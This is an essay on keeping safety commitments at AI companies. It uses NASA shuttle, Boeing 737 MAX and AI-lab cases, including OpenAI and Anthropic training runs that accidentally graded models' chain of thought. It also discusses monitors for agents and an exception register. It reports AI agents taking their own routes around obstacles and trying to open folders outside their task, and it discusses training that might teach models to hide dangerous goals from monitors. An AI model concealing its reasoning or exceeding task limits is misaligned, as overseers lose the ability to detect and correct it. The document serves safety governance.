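In nearly every case, the people who could set the commitment aside stood to gain from it. But OpenAI still slowed Astra and Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so a conflict of interest doesn't always lead people to abandon a commitment. Seven cases are too few to measure how much any arrangement helps, especially since investigators rarely examine commitments that hold without incident.

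### Technical enforcement

A technical limit, such as Replit's separation of test and live databases, works even when nobody is paying attention. But such limits can have flaws, as OpenAI's agents showed, and a missing limit looks the same as a working one until someone tests it.

OpenAI's policy against rewarding models for reasoning that looks good needed this kind of testing. The company relies on monitoring its models' written reasoning, and a model trained with such rewards might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some training runs had broken the policy. In those runs, the graders (AI models that score another model's work) could see the reasoning as well as the result.

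Nobody seems to have decided to make an exception. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found the breach after it built a system that automatically detects training against the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs. Outsiders had not suspected the breach, and an earlier Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake.

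OpenAI concluded that the breach had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and monitors' measured ability to detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the breach had raised about releasing the models.

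The remaining concern was about rare effects. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader penalized it each time, only 15 attempts per million would be affected (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic error). OpenAI's measurements would miss this, but training runs are so large that the penalties might still teach a model not to mention such goals. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that training had suppressed such warning signs.

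The review improved OpenAI's published account, because the company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before releasing it. OpenAI did not reveal the scale of its training, a commercially sensitive fact that the reviewer considered the most important omission. The reviewer also thought the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable results.

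Anthropic had made a similar mistake more than once. An error exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research estimated that someone could have noticed it in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. The 8% rate supports this estimate, because the chance that 100 samples include no faulty one is about 1 in 4,000. But the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding a separate error that affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples, so faults that rare need an automatic scan like OpenAI's.

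### Stop authority

Technical limits cover only the dangers that their designers foresaw, so someone also has to be able to halt the work. A company should name the person on duty at each hour, let that person act alone, and specify who may restart the work and on what evidence. Barkett and colleagues add that managers under pressure to ship should not be able to override a decision to halt.

Most of the evidence for stop authority comes from accidents such as *Challenger*, where engineers lacked it. These accidents show that a halt would have helped on the day, but not how often employees would use the authority or how often they would stop work unnecessarily. A year without a stop may mean that there was no cause for one or that nobody dared. A company can find out which by staging a realistic alert without warning and seeing whether the person on duty halts the test.

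AI agents may need a way to stop too. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that in all three groups of incidents they studied, the agents had met an obstacle on the approved route to their goal and found their own route. They recommend "sanctioned exits", which would let an agent report that it is stuck and end the task. These should be easy to try, but an agent that scores better by finishing may still not use them.

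### A safety function outside the delivery chain

After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA put engineers with no responsibility for schedule or cost in control of technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in July 2005. On that flight, a large piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and missed the shuttle. NASA then grounded the shuttle for almost a year.

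The reform's hardest test came in June 2006, before the next launch, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying until engineers had redesigned another foam-covered part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their disagreement but did not appeal, because they thought the foam threatened the vehicle more than the astronauts, who could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. The shuttle flew safely that July.

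The new arrangement got the objection to the person in charge, in writing and with reasons, which NASA had failed to do in 1986. It did not prevent Griffin, the official responsible for the whole programme, from overruling the objectors. Someone has to weigh a vehicle's risk against other goals, and he did so openly. But the safe flight doesn't show that he was right, just as earlier safe flights did not show that the O-rings were sound.

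The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without losing a crew. Even at the earlier loss rate of 2 in 113 flights, the chance of this would have been about 68%. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit. The record is therefore weak evidence of how much the technical authority itself contributed.

Independent engineers can also end up knowing too little about the work they judge. NASA later divided the authority among specialists in engineering, safety and health, who worked alongside projects but answered to a separate line of management. An AI company could similarly place safety engineers in its training teams and have someone outside those teams decide their pay and promotions.

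### Renewed hazard analysis when a system changes

MCAS, a new flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had made a different kind of commitment to Southwest Airlines in December 2011. It agreed to pay $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new 737s interchangeably, according to a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A separate clause covered training costs beyond ten hours. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on this contract alone, according to CBS News.

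In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and tilt the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

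Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS's expanded role, although some of its engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS could act on bad data from a single failed sensor. In June 2016, another asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it wasn't, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position. Colleagues answered each question separately, and nobody reopened the whole analysis.

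Boeing is partly right in maintaining that it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw it during flight tests. The aviation news service AIN (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers, who needed the information to judge the risk, did not.

A company can reduce this danger by listing in advance the changes that reopen the analysis. For MCAS, the list might have included any change that let it move the stabiliser further, more often or over a wider range of speeds. For an AI agent, it might include new tools, internet access or further training. The list has to be specific, because a developer can always call a change minor. The Columbian quotes federal investigators' finding that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and so did not focus on MCAS.

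Risk can also rise without a redesign, as staff relax one safeguard after another. To detect this, Denney and Pai (2024) propose attaching measurements with fixed thresholds to a safety case in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. In their example of an aircraft that taxis itself, the target is at most one runway overrun in a million operations. Overruns are too rare to give timely warning, so the operator also counts how often each safeguard fails, such as when a camera system does not disengage when it should. If these failures become more common, the operator can reopen the analysis before an accident, although the method can only catch dangers that somebody thought to measure.

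### Outside checks and penalties

An outside check is weak if the company being checked decides what the inspector looks at. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, the company it was supposed to check. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the arrangement did not ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were independent enough.

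A company can also influence what an assessor publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR disclosed this, and nothing suggests that the staff removed a finding, but readers cannot check whether they did. Assessors are more useful if they choose their own samples and can at least report what a company withheld.

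Boeing's agreement with Southwest shows how a penalty can make a commitment last. The parties fixed the sum in advance, they could easily tell whether it was due, and Southwest had a strong incentive to collect it. AI companies could strengthen a safety commitment in the same way by agreeing to pay customers a set amount for each day an agent runs without its promised monitor.

A large penalty also carries a danger, because it gives employees a reason to relabel the event that triggers it, as Boeing's employees did when they played down how new MCAS was. A safety contract should therefore set a much larger penalty for a concealed lapse than for one the company reports promptly.

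### An exception from request to closure

Even a good rule will sometimes be impractical. Suppose a company requires a live monitor on every agent that handles customer records. The monitor is a separate AI model that reads the agent's actions and pages staff if it finds a problem. A software update has changed one agent's log format so that the monitor can't read it, and the repair will take six days. The team wants to run the agent without the monitor for a week to meet a customer's deadline.

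The team first has to explain why the work can't wait and what the monitor has been catching. In the last 1,200 runs, the monitor flagged two genuine problems, both attempts to open folders outside the task. The team plans 140 runs during the week, so at the same rate there is about a 21% chance of at least one such attempt. Because this estimate is based on only two events, the chance could plausibly be as high as 52% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Neither figure includes problems that the monitor missed.

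The team's request therefore has to show that the agent would do little harm even if it misbehaved. As compensating controls, the team proposes that the agent work on a copy of the records, on a computer with no network connection, and that a person review its changes before anyone applies them to the live records. The log will sit on a separate machine where the agent can't alter it. Before the first run, an engineer from another team will try to open a public web page and a forbidden folder from inside the environment, and both attempts must fail.

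The head of safety, who does not report to the product's managers, decides. This approver accepts the plan but makes the team remove bank details from the copied records. If the answer had been no, the team could have appealed to the chief executive, who would have to give the board written reasons for overruling the decision. The register then contains this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | A live monitor watches every agent that handles customer records |
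| Exception | One record-cleaning agent, up to 140 runs without the live monitor |
| Reason | Monitor cannot read the new log format; repair due in six days |
| Evidence | Two genuine alerts in the last 1,200 runs; results of the access tests |
| Compensating controls | Copied records without bank details, no network, separate log, human review of changes |
| Owner | The team leader, by name |
| Approver | The head of safety, by name |
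| Period | Monday 11 January, 9:00, to Monday 18 January, 9:00 |
| Ends early if | The agent makes a second attempt to leave its task folder, or any control fails |
| Exceptions to this rule in 12 months | Two, including this one; a third triggers a review |
| Result | Owner reports by 25 January |

The exception has an early end date because a second attempt suggests that the agent's behaviour has changed. If it had not changed, two or more attempts in 140 runs would happen only about 2% of the time. The agent's access credentials stop working at 9:00 on the second Monday, so nobody has to remember the expiry date. An extension needs a new request and counts as another exception.

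Once the monitor works again, it reads the week's log, and the owner records the results. A clean log would be evidence that the controls were adequate for these 140 runs, but not a reason to give up the monitor.

The register counts exceptions to each rule across all teams, because three teams could each make one request without seeing a pattern. Three exceptions in a year is an arbitrary trigger for a review, and a company with thousands of agents would need a different one. The exact number matters less than choosing it before anyone has a request to defend. NASA waived its O-ring launch constraint six times in a row, and a trigger like this would have forced a review at the third waiver.

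### The costs, and how to revise a rule

Approval takes time, and a team that waits three days for an answer may stop asking. The company can give the approver one working day to decide on routine requests, with the rule staying in force if no answer comes. It also needs a deputy who can decide at night and at weekends.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose a real breach happens on one day in a thousand, and the monitor detects 95% of breaches but also raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. Staff will see about 21 false alarms for every real one, but only about seven false alarms a year. If each one stops work for half a day, the total loss is under four days a year. With a hundred such systems, someone would be dealing with a false alarm on most days. The company would then have good reason to use the record of past alarms to improve the monitor before staff learn to ignore it.

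Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Users who approve 97% of an agent's requests may be following a procedure that no longer protects them. Each rule should therefore include the danger it addresses, the evidence that would justify dropping it and the deadline for its next review. If nobody carries out the review, the rule should remain, because automatic expiry would let managers remove a safeguard by skipping the review.

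Paperwork can replace judgement even when everyone completes it properly. The Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. A direct test of how pilots would respond when MCAS acted on a false reading might have helped, whereas more forms would not have. Barkett and colleagues suggest a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Pre-mortems can also become a formality, so reviewers should spend some of their time testing safeguards and comparing past predictions with what happened.

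A good revision procedure requires anyone who wants to relax a rule to show what will serve the rule's purpose instead. Uber did this only partly when it removed the second operator from its test vehicles. Someone outside the delivery chain then decides, and staff can object in writing. The decision should also set a threshold for restoring the old rule, such as a set number of blocked attempts per thousand runs.

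A looser rule should not apply to a release already under review. Otherwise, teams would have the most reason to seek a revision just before the rule stopped them. This delay may let a bad rule block good work for a few more weeks, but a temporary exception can deal with that, and it leaves a record that the revised rule would not.

A commitment to tighten a rule also needs an owner and a deadline. The inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. The FAA agreed, but the inspector general still lists the recommendation as open.
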